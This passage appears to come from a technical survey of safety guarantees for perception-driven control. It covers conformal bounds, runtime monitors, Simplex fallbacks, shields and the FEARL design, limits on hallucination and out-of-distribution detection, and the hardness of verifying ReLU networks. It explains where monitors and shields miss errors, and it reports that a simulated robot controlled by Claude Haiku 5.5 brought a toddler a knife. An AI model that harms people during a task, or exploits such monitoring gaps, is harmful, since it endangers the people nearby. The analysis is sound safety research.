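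The simplest remedy is to record new runs after every change to the controller. Recording 99 runs is easy in simulation but expensive on a road. The recording also has to come last, because an engineer who adjusts the controller in response to the new bound needs another set of runs.

Evidence gathered separately for each state is less sensitive to the controller. A network that uses only the current image and meets its contract in every state and condition will meet it whichever states the controller visits. The probabilities in a confusion matrix also hold whichever states it visits, provided the states within each class look sufficiently alike. The drone was an exception because its perception system also used earlier images. Its errors therefore depended on the path it had flown, so Li and colleagues sampled along its planned path. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean,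 Matni and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that holds in a neighbourhood of the training data, assuming the relationships between states, images and estimates are smooth enough. The bound applies to a new controller only while the system stays in this neighbourhood.

Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for a shift of limited size. If switching to the new controller changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, the engineer can calibrate for a risk of 2% instead of 5%. With 99 runs, the bound becomes the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, and the risk with the new controller is still at most 5%. However, the engineer has to know the size of the shift. If the new controller regularly visits states that the old one never reached, the change can be close to 100 percentage points, and then no finite bound is valid.

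Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the bound during operation instead. After each estimate it updates the risk level α that determines the next bound:

next α = α + γ(0.05 − m),

where m is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss lowers α and so widens the bound. In the long run about 5% of errors exceed their bounds, however the images change.

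A long-run average is not enough for a braking car, because errors can occur consecutively. With γ = 0.05, 200 good estimates in a row raise α from 0.05 to 0.55 and make the bound very narrow. If the images then suddenly become difficult, 12 consecutive errors can exceed the bound before α falls to zero and the bound becomes infinite. At 20 m/s, the car travels 12 metres in that time. The method also requires the true distance after every image, so the car would need a second, reliable sensor to measure it.

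## Detecting errors and blocking unsafe actions during operation

Robot developers increasingly use networks much too large for any of the proofs described so far. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced a vision-language-action model that Google DeepMind uses to control robots in the real world. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, mention an openly available model of this kind with seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition. They list certified robustness among the field's open problems.

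In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten household and industrial tasks. Every model managed to walk to a goal without disturbing a package. But together the models put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

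*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios designed to expose failures. The models were nearly always safe when they handled these situations in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

If nobody can prove in advance that a network is correct, engineers can still check it while it runs. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when it detects a possible error. Another component then has to prevent the error from causing harm.

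### Checks against sensors, physics and time

A monitor can give a guarantee if it compares the network's output with a measurement whose error has a known limit. Suppose the braking car also has a radar that is always within 0.5 metres of the true distance. If the camera estimate is within 1.5 metres of the radar reading, it must be within 2 metres of the true distance. This proves that the perception network met a 2-metre error budget for that image, however large the network is. The guarantee depends on the radar's error limit, and the monitor can't use radar to check that the object ahead is a pedestrian.

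A monitor can also check distance estimates against the laws of motion. At 20 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle falls by 1 metre between images. If every estimate is within 2 metres of the truth, the change from one estimate to the next can be wrong by at most 4 metres. If the estimate jumps from 30 to 35 metres when it should have fallen to 29, the change is wrong by 6 metres, so at least one of the two estimates must be off by more than 2 metres. The alarm is never false if the speed is right and the obstacle is stationary. However, the check can miss a steady overestimate, which is the error that puts the braking car most at risk. A network that always overestimates the distance by 5 metres passes because the error cancels out in the difference.

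Checks over time can also suppress false alarms. Suppose a network falsely detects an obstacle in 1% of images, independently of one another. A car that takes 20 images a second and brakes at every detection would brake unnecessarily about every five seconds. If it brakes only after two consecutive detections, this happens about every eight minutes. However, it also reacts to real obstacles one image later, during which it travels another metre at 20 m/s. The method helps much less when errors tend to occur in consecutive images.

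### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing networks

Often no second sensor measures the same thing, so engineers look for signs that the network may be unreliable on a given input. One sign is a high out-of-distribution score, which measures how much the input differs from the training data. A simple version records the values of one hidden layer for many training images and fits a normal distribution to them. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces values too far from the mean.

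The ranking argument behind conformal prediction guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms. If an engineer scores 999 ordinary images and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, a new ordinary image has a 1% chance of exceeding it. At 20 images a second, that still means 720 false alarms an hour. The argument gives no such guarantee about missed errors, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unusual that might appear on a road. Unfamiliar images are also not always the ones the network misreads. A car with an odd paint job may cause an alarm even though the network estimates its distance correctly, and low sun may lead to errors even though it is common in the training data.

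An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. The more their outputs differ, the harder the image is likely to be. If five networks estimate a distance, a range of 29 to 31 metres suggests an easy image, while a range of 22 to 35 metres suggests a hard one. Running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one, and networks trained on the same images may still agree on a wrong answer.

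### How well learned detectors work

MEND, Alrasheed and colleagues' method for finding hallucinations in world models, resembles the out-of-distribution score but is learned. During training, its detector, a network with 10.3 million parameters, receives the true next state of the environment with noise added and learns in which direction to move the noisy state to correct it. In use, the detector receives the world model's prediction instead and flags it as a probable hallucination if it needs a large correction.

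Alrasheed and colleagues counted the less accurate half of all predictions as wrong and measured how often a wrong prediction got a higher score than a right one. Guessing would achieve 50%. MEND achieved 80% in one simulated environment and 69% in another, while a score based on a single normal distribution achieved 65% and 63%. MEND's results are modest. If its scores for right and wrong predictions followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of right predictions would catch about a third of the wrong ones in the first environment and 17% in the second.

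Another check inferred the action from the predicted movement and compared it with the action taken, but it did no better than chance, at 49%. The world model had received the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually fitted the action. A check is of little use if it relies on information the network has already used.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) checks a robot's actions before the robot carries them out. Its detector receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's own state and a proposed sequence of five actions, and scores the sequence's validity. If the score is too low, the vision-language-action model must propose another. On a test set of about 100,000 sequences, the detector let 2.0% of the invalid ones pass and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones.

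Both rates are low, but the share of rejections that are mistaken depends on how common invalid actions are. About 5% of the sequences were invalid in the data as Sun and colleagues originally collected them. At that share, roughly half of all rejections would be of valid actions. The labels are also uncertain, because they come from another network, a critic that predicts future reward. A correction lowers the critic's scores for actions shortly before a recorded failure, such as a collision or a dropped object.

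In simulated manipulation tasks, the detector raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking randomly among several proposals brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the detector's selection. The success rate measures only completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether the detector prevented accidents. In a sample of 60 failed runs, the detector classified 52% of the sequences as valid, compared with 84% in successful runs.

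The design can also let unsafe actions through. The detector is off for the first 20 steps of each run. After that, if it rejects five proposals in a row, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value anyway, because the system has no safe alternative. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds, and the checks and repeated proposals together raise the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. A robot arm on a table may be able to wait that long, but a car at 20 m/s travels 22 metres during one such step.

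Other developers use large models as monitors. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model with improved detection of people near a robot and reports that the model halts a humanoid. Like MEND and Pre-VLA, such a monitor is an unverified network, so its measured error rates apply only to situations like those in the tests.

### Handing control to a fallback

In a common design called the Simplex architecture, the large network controls the system until a monitor raises an alarm. A simple, verified controller then takes over. For the braking car, this fallback controller could brake fully.

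Engineers have to find the recoverable set, which contains all states from which the fallback keeps the system safe. At 20 m/s, the car is in this set if the obstacle is more than 25.7 metres away. Engineers also have to prove that the car is still in the set when control switches to the fallback, whatever the large network did before.

This proof has to account for every delay. Suppose the monitor needs 0.2 seconds, or four of the car's steps, to examine an image and switch controllers, and the brake stays off in the meantime. The car travels almost 4 metres and slows to 19.5 m/s, and full braking from that speed takes another 24.4 metres. The camera therefore has to take the image that triggers the alarm while the obstacle is more than 28.4 metres away. If the measured distance can exceed the true distance by half a metre, the threshold rises to 28.9 metres.

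Whether there is a guarantee depends on what triggers the switch. If the monitor switches whenever a trusted sensor shows that the car has reached the threshold, the proof doesn't depend on the large network. If it switches only when a learned detector suspects an error, the car is unprotected whenever the detector misses one. The fallback also needs its own source of information, because even a verified braking controller can brake too late if it relies on the same wrong distance estimate as the network it replaces.

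Returning control to the large network also needs a rule. Two controllers that each stabilise a system can make it unstable if the monitor switches rapidly between them, so designers usually require a clear margin or a minimum waiting time before switching back. Some systems cannot simply stop as a fallback. An aircraft has to keep flying, so the proof has to cover its flight until it lands or a pilot takes over.

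A shield replaces individual actions rather than the whole controller. Suppose the obstacle is 26 metres away, the car is moving at 20 m/s, and the network outputs a braking command of 0.2. One step later the car would be 25 metres from the obstacle at 19.8 m/s, and it would need 25.3 metres to stop under full braking, so the shield rejects the command. It could apply 0.6 instead, which would leave the car just enough room to stop.

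Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, point out two drawbacks of shields. Finding a safe action to replace an unsafe one can take too long when the action must meet several requirements and be chosen from a continuous range. The replacement may also suit the robot's task poorly, even if it is close to the original action. They add that a shield alone provides no measure, before the robot is in use, of how much the network will depend on it.

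### FEARL: a small safety network behind a large model

Corsi and colleagues propose a design called FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), in which only a small network needs verification. A large model condenses the camera image and the written instruction into a context vector, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety network uses this vector and readings from a few range or position sensors to select the action. It has 64 hidden nodes in two layers of 32, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

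With s for the sensor readings, z for the context vector and R for a set of dangerous readings, each safety requirement has the form

if s is in R, the action chosen for (s, z) is not a banned one, for every possible z.

Because the requirement covers every context vector, a hallucination in the large model cannot cause a violation. In a version for the braking car, the large model would interpret the scene, and the safety network would also receive the distance from a radar. The requirement would be to brake fully whenever the radar distance is close to the stopping distance. The car would then brake even if the large model missed the obstacle. But if the large model reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, the car might brake unnecessarily, because braking is never banned.

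Training alone rarely produces a network that meets safety requirements for every input. Corsi and colleagues therefore use a verifier called ε-ProVe, which divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses samples of 3,500 points to identify which boxes are safe. While the robot operates, the network's action goes ahead unchanged if the input falls in one of these boxes. For any other input, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

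They tested the design in three simulated settings. In a two-dimensional playground, an agent must not move towards a nearby border. Indoors, a wheeled robot measures distances with a laser scanner (LiDAR) along 11 rays and must not drive or turn towards obstacles within 0.2 metres. It moves at most 0.063 metres per step, so the rule applies about three steps before contact. This robot used either a custom-built large model or SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model. Outdoors, a four-legged robot must not walk towards a boundary within 2 metres.

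| Setting | Certified share of inputs | Actions replaced | Violations without / with shield | Success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

The shield eliminated all violations in these tests, usually with little effect on task performance. However, SmolVLA's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. An episode can last 500 steps, so that rate can mean five or six replacements per run. SmolVLA also needed nine times as many replacements as the custom model despite its larger certified share, because the number of replacements depends on how often the robot encounters uncertified inputs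 and proposes unsafe actions for them.

The certified share can also make a network look safer than it is. In the outdoor setting, the rules ban nothing for 75% of combinations of position and heading, so any network would be safe in those cases. The 17.3% of inputs without a certificate could all fall within the remaining 25%, and would then make up more than two thirds of the cases in which a rule applies.

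Corsi and colleagues then tested a variant on a physical robot without retraining it. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot had no collisions, whereas without the shield it collided in 27.8% of runs. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in simulation. Using separate sensors helped in one failure, when the tracking system gave the large model a wrong position. The robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles because the safety rules relied only on the LiDAR.

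### Where the FEARL guarantee ends

The shield does not check actions on certified inputs. The certificate is statistical: with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of these inputs in the simulated settings violate a rule. This limits the share of inputs that lead to violations, not how often the robot encounters them. If the indoor robot with the custom model spent all its time in one hundredth of the input space, and all the remaining violations lay there, it could break a rule in 39% of its steps. The violation rate in the tests was far lower, but the certificate doesn't rule out this worst case. For rules this simple, a shield could check every action with almost no extra computation. Skipping checks saves more computation when the shield has to search for a safe action.

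The guarantee also assumes that the safety sensors are accurate. On the physical robot, if the LiDAR gets no valid reading along a ray, the software assumes that the path is clear for 3 metres. Neither the safety network nor the shield can then detect an obstacle that returns no usable signal, such as a reflective surface at some angles. The 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 16 centimetres at a distance of half a metre, wide enough for a chair leg. In the outdoor setting, the safety reading is the robot's position, so a tracking error like the one in the indoor test would undermine the guarantee.

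The rules can conflict. The indoor robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forwards. The rules ban turning left and driving forwards when an obstacle is close on its left, and turning right and driving forwards when one is close on its right. When there are close obstacles on both sides, the rules ban all three actions, and the shield has no safe replacement. Adding a stop action that is always permitted would solve this for a slow robot on wheels.

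Finally, FEARL covers only requirements that engineers can express using the safety sensors' readings. Corsi and colleagues give an example of one it can't cover, that a robot should not place a glass near the edge of a table. Range sensors also would not have kept Claude Haiku 5.5 from bringing a toddler a knife, because the readings would have been the same for a spoon.

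## Hallucinations that no method can rule out

An obstacle that returns no LiDAR signal gives the same reading as a clear path, so no software that relies on the LiDAR alone can tell the two apart. Cameras have the same limit. In the earlier example of a dark road with and without a pedestrian in a dark coat, the two images differ by at most 0.04 at every pixel. If noise can change each pixel by up to 0.03, the camera could produce the image halfway between them whether or not the pedestrian is there.

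If the same image can come from an empty road or from a road with a pedestrian, a perception network that always gives the same answer for it will either report a pedestrian on the empty road or miss the one who is there. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the network is then wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A larger network or more training data doesn't help either, since the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

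### Feasible sets and the kernel size

Researchers who study image reconstruction have worked out this limit in the most detail. To shorten an MRI scan, for example, the scanner records only part of the data needed for a full image, and a network fills in the rest. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, describe such tasks with a forward model:

y = f(x) + e.

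Here x is the true image, f is the measurement process, e is noise with magnitude below ε, and y is the measurement. The true image comes from a set of realistic images. A decoder is any method that turns y into one or more reconstructions of x. For a car, x would be the scene on the road, f the camera, and the decoder the perception network.

The feasible set of a measurement y contains every realistic x that could have produced y. Its diameter is the largest distance between two of its members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter across all measurements. The term "kernel" comes from linear algebra, where the kernel of f contains all the changes to x that leave f(x) unchanged.

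Suppose a sensor records only the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and the true values are either (0, 1) or (1, 0). The measurement is 0.5 in both cases. If the distance between two images is the largest difference at any pixel, the kernel size is 1. A decoder that returns (0.5, 0.5) is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. One that returns (0, 1) is right in the first case and wrong by 1 in the second.

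The worst-case error of any decoder is at least half the kernel size. To prove this, let x and x′ be two realistic images that can both produce y, and let z be the decoder's output for y. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖,

so at least one of the distances on the right is half of ‖x − x′‖ or more. Either image may be the true one, so the decoder's worst error is at least that large. Applying this to pairs as far apart as possible gives half the kernel size.

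Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, prove this bound for nonlinear forward models and very general measures of distance. They also show that the best decoder returns the centre of the feasible set, the point whose distance to the farthest member is smallest. If x is a single number, the centre is the midpoint between the two extremes, and the worst error is half the kernel size. In more dimensions the worst error can be larger. For example, if the feasible set is three images at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, each image is 0.58 from the centre, rather than 0.5.

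### Details that a decoder has to invent

A decoder is consistent if applying the forward model to its output reproduces the measurement to within the noise. If the output is also realistic, both it and the true image belong to the feasible set, so the error cannot exceed the set's diameter. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that a consistent decoder with realistic outputs never hallucinates a detail larger than the kernel size.

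They define a hallucination as detail transfer, in which the decoder adds a false but realistic detail to the true image. A decoder hallucinates a detail t of size η on the true image x, for a given set of noise values, under these conditions:

- The image x + t is realistic.
- For every noise value in the set, the output is within η of x + t and at least η away from x.
- For at least one of these noise values, the decoder returns x + t itself.

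The detail can also be something missing, such as a tumour that the decoder removes. The size η measures how far the output is from the truth, so it can be smaller than the detail.

A consistent decoder can only hallucinate details that barely change the measurement. For a hallucinated detail t, both x and x + t must match the measurement to within ε, so f(x) and f(x + t) differ by at most 2ε. The pedestrian in the dark coat is such a detail, because it changes the measurement by 0.04, which is less than 2ε = 0.06.

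Iagaru and colleagues also show that a consistent decoder transfers a detail t to x because it is too accurate on x + t. For example, a network that always detects a pedestrian in a dark coat on a road will also report one when the road is empty, whenever noise makes the images of the two scenes identical.

Their next theorem shows when hallucinations are inevitable. Let D be the diameter of the feasible set of y, and let η be any size below D/2. A decoder with realistic outputs hallucinates a detail of size η on some image in the feasible set if it meets either of these conditions:

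- It is too stable: when noise changes y, all outputs stay within η of one of the outputs for y.
- It is consistent, and its outputs for y are all within η of each other.

The proof for consistent decoders uses two images in the feasible set that are more than 2η apart, which exist because D is more than 2η. Any output z is more than η away from at least one of them. If x is that image and t = z − x, then the decoder has returned the realistic image x + t for a measurement that x could have produced, and its other outputs for y are within η of x + t. A decoder that returns a single image always meets the requirement that its outputs be close together, so it hallucinates whenever it is consistent and realistic and the feasible set has more than one member.

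Developers sometimes add noise to the training data to make a network more stable. According to Iagaru and colleagues, this does not protect against hallucinations, because a decoder that is too stable has to hallucinate. Too little stability is also a problem. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) show in *The troublesome kernel* that if a decoder correctly reconstructs two very different images with nearly identical measurements, a tiny change in the measurement must greatly change its output. In one of their tests, random noise was enough to make an MRI network add a dark area absent from the original image.

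### Estimating the limit from data

Nobody can list all realistic images, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate feasible sets from a dataset. For a measurement y, their algorithm applies the forward model to every image in the dataset and keeps those whose output matches y to within the noise. The largest distance between two of these images is the estimate of D. This estimate is never too high, because adding images can only enlarge the set, and it converges to D if the dataset grows to cover all kinds of realistic images. Half the estimate is therefore a lower bound on any decoder's worst error, but showing that a decoder is safe would require an upper bound.

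The first test used handwritten digits, blurred and reduced from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. Three networks were trained to restore the originals, one without noise and two with noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6. No two digits in the dataset have the same reduced image, so the kernel size without noise is zero. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test images without a hallucination, although its training data contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. Hallucinations appeared at a noise level of 0.3 and became worse and more frequent at 0.6, where the network turned a 4 into a 9.

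For MRI, they used more than 16,500 brain images and a network that reconstructs scans taken eight times faster than normal. The algorithm found no two images with measurements similar enough to count as the same, so they constructed pairs by taking a detail from one scan, removing the part of it that the fast scan would register, and blending the rest into another scan. Adding or removing blood vessels, replacing a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the brain) or adding a cyst in this way produced realistic images. None of these changes appeared in the network's reconstructions, so it would have missed the cyst in a real patient with such a scan. But a mass from another scan looked very different after they removed the part that the fast scan would register, so a consistent decoder could not have invented that mass.

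They also replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The network's worst error on a pair was rarely as small as half the distance between the two images, but was of the same order of magnitude.

The satellite experiment used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to sharpen images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. In one case, Iagaru and colleagues changed the condition of some buildings without visibly affecting the coarse image, so no decoder could determine their condition from it. In another, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the part of the change that did not affect the coarse image only blurred them. A decoder consistent with the coarse image can therefore be trusted to show something similar there.

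The dataset had only 179 image pairs, too few to find two whole images with the same measurement. Cutting the images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gave more than 160,000 examples, and the algorithm found many matches among them. The model's errors were often close to the lower bound, which suggests it returned images near the centre of the feasible set and avoided sharp details. Because the algorithm treats each patch separately, some matches are unlikely in context, such as farmland in the middle of a forest.

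### From images to the distance of an obstacle

The lower bound of half the kernel size also applies to distance estimates if x stands for the whole scene and two scenes are compared only by how far away the obstacle is. Suppose the earlier camera, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shows a car 60 pixels wide. If cars are between 1.6 and 2.0 metres wide, this one is between 26.7 and 33.3 metres away. Unless the image gives some other clue, such as the model of the car, no estimator can guarantee an error below 3.3 metres, even with a noise-free camera. The limit doubles for a car twice as far away.

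A proof that the error stays below 2 metres is then possible only if the specification excludes some of these scenes. A perception surrogate that produces only one image per state can exclude them without anyone noticing, because every car it shows at a given distance has the same width.

The guarantee for consistent decoders is harder to use because the forward model needs a whole scene, and a distance estimator returns only a number. To check the estimate, a program would have to search for a scene that has the obstacle at that distance and reproduces the image. The method of pasting details into images doesn't apply, because it requires a known, linear forward model. A camera's image is not linear in the scene, since near objects hide those behind them.

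The decoder with the smallest worst-case error is the wrong one for braking. It returns the centre of the feasible set, 30 metres, which may be 3.3 metres too long. An estimate of 26.7 metres may be 6.7 metres too short, but it is never too long, so the car brakes in time. A limit on accuracy therefore does not always limit safety, although braking early has its own drawbacks.

The theorems also do not show how often errors occur, because they allow the worst noise within the limit. Random noise can be much less harmful. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, independently at each pixel, and the dark coat changes every pixel it covers by 0.04. If a program knows which pixels to compare, and both cases are equally likely, the best possible test is wrong 9% of the time when the coat covers four pixels and less than once in ten billion times when it covers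 100. Glare changes many pixels together, so its effect doesn't average out this way.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, study how a sensor limits performance on a whole task. One of their motivating questions is whether a car with only cameras has a minimum collision rate that no software could lower. For a single decision, let q be the chance of success with the best action chosen without any sensor, and let I be the information in bits that the sensor provides about the state. The chance of success p with any controller then satisfies

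p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

If q, the best success rate possible without a sensor, is 50%, a sensor that provides 0.1 bits of information allows a success rate of at most 68%, and one that provides 0.5 bits allows at most 89%. The limit depends on the task. If one fixed path avoids every obstacle, q is 100% and the robot needs no sensor.

For tasks with many steps, the original method overestimates how much a sensor can contribute, because it calculates the information for a system without feedback control. A good controller keeps the system within a narrow range of states, so the sensor provides less information. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, use this to derive a tighter lower bound on the cost of any controller, where cost measures how badly it performs. In a simple problem with a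 known optimum, their bound reached more than 80% of the true minimum cost at moderate sensor noise. Engineers could use such bounds to reject a sensor before designing software for it.

### Ways out

A second sensor shrinks the feasible set to the states that fit both measurements. If a radar with an error of at most 0.5 metres reads 30 metres, the range of 26.7 to 33.3 metres shrinks to 29.5 to 30.5. The second sensor has to measure something that the first one misses. Another ordinary camera may not help detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, but a thermal camera could detect the pedestrian's body heat.

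Several images from the same camera can also help, because a stationary car appears to grow as the camera approaches it. Suppose the car's apparent width grows from 45 to 60 pixels while the camera moves 10 metres closer, which takes half a second at 20 m/s. If both widths are correct to within half a pixel, the car is now between 27.8 and 32.5 metres away, whatever its real width. Two consecutive images, taken only 1 metre apart, would narrow the distance only to between 20 and 63 metres.

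When there still isn't enough information, the network can abstain. This avoids a false output about a pedestrian, but the car still has to act. If it braked hard every time, it would often stop on empty roads. Slowing down gives it time to collect more images, and a pedestrian covers more pixels as the car gets closer.

A perception system can also report the whole feasible set, such as "between 26.7 and 33.3 metres". This answer is true, and the controller can act on the lower end, as with the inverse perception contracts of Miao and colleagues. The theorem about consistent decoders no longer implies a hallucination, because the outputs are not close together. However, the usual error measures penalise such an answer. Iagaru and colleagues score a set by its worst member, so this range has an error of up to 6.7 metres, compared with 3.3 for the midpoint.

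### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system that abstains has to recognise the inputs it cannot handle. Iagaru and colleagues face a similar problem, because their guarantees require realistic outputs. They note that checking whether an output is realistic is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, which has no general guarantees.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a program can learn to recognise unfamiliar data when it trains only on familiar data. The paper defines the task as learnable if, as the training set grows, the program's error approaches the lowest possible for programs of its type. This must hold for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

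The task is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, meaning that the same image can come from either. The better answer for such an image depends on how common unfamiliar data will be once the system is in use, which can't be determined from the training set. The images of the empty road and the dark coat overlap in this way.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard fully connected networks can learn to do this for all non-overlapping data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, although there are astronomically many of them. With a single familiar class, the detector would also have to be able to represent almost every way of dividing the possible images into familiar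 and unfamiliar. The task becomes learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the data. Even under this definition, detection is not always possible when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is possible if unfamiliar data always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar data. The detector then accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example, so no unfamiliar input passes, and false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Detection is also possible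 if the probability distributions are smooth and don't overlap. For a road camera, however, nobody can guarantee a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Detecting hallucinations with and without labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a similar limit for language models. Their proof uses a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. A detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. To succeed, the detector must settle, after some finite time, on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

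Detecting hallucinations from examples is provably possible exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples, a problem known as language identification. If the learner can identify the world, the detector can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, if a detector exists, the learner can use it to test each world on a list of candidates for hallucinations, treating the world as if it were a language model. The learner eventually settles on the first world that contains all the examples and passes the test.

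A simple case shows how detection can fail. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the numbers up to n are true, and in one further world all numbers are true. The model produces every number, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. Suppose the detector receives only the number 1, again and again. It would receive the same examples in world 1, so it must eventually report a hallucination. The examples then switch to 2 until it reports a hallucination again, then to 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so these are also valid examples from the world in which all numbers are true. The detector keeps reporting hallucinations in that world, so it never settles on the right answer.

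Detection is easy for other lists. If world i contains the multiples of i, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals i, which identifies the world. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this list as one for which detection is impossible, but the error does not affect their theorem.

Detection becomes possible if the detector is also shown every false statement eventually, marked as false, because it can then check whether the model would produce each one. It never raises a false alarm, and if the model hallucinates at all, the detector eventually detects it. This works for every list of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there is no limit on how long it takes. The proof also assumes that every label is correct. It covers whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a car's monitor has to judge each output as it arrives.

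For a perception network, labelled errors could be recorded images where a more accurate sensor showed that the network's estimate was wrong. These can help a detector learn which images the network gets wrong, but they cannot help with the image halfway between the empty road and the dark coat, because its correct label is sometimes "clear" and sometimes "pedestrian".

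## Computational limits and proofs that turn out to be wrong

A verifier may be unable to prove that a perception network interprets an image correctly, even when the image contains all the information the network needs. The computation can take too long, and for some kinds of network no algorithm can decide every case. A verifier can also report a proof that is wrong, either because its code has a bug or because the network running in the car computes something slightly different from the network in the proof.

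### Why verification is as hard as 3-SAT

A verifier for a ReLU network has to decide whether any permitted input leads to a bad output. This problem is in the class NP, so every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

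To show this, researchers translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three terms each, for example

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In this example, any choice with B true works. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas.

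In the translation, each variable becomes a network input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Values in between have no meaning in the formula, so the network needs a way to exclude them. Two ReLUs compute the distance from one half:

|x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x).

Between 0 and 1 this distance reaches ½ only at the two ends, so requiring |x − ½| = ½ forces x to be 0 or 1. The term "A" then has the value x, and "not A" has the value 1 − x. A clause becomes

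1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms).

If all three terms are false, the sum is 0 and the clause has the value 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives 0 or less, and the clause has the value 1.

A single output y can combine both requirements. The network adds up the distances |x − ½| for all variables and subtracts the ReLU term of each clause. With n variables, y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. In the example, which has three variables, the target is therefore 1.5. Setting only B to true gives 1.5, setting all three variables to false gives 0.5, and setting all three inputs to ½ gives 0. A verifier that decides whether y can reach 1.5 therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution. The network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, for a total of eight in the example.

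Katz and colleagues published the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the proof and repaired them. The component meant to force inputs to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. The proof also used the input itself as the short evidence for a "yes" answer, without showing that the input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use whether each ReLU is on or off as the evidence, which leaves only a linear programme that can be solved quickly.

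They also proved the version with a single hidden layer. They show that the problem stays NP-complete even if every weight and bias is either c or −c for some fixed number c, so simplifying the network in these ways doesn't make verification easy.

### What the hardness result means in practice

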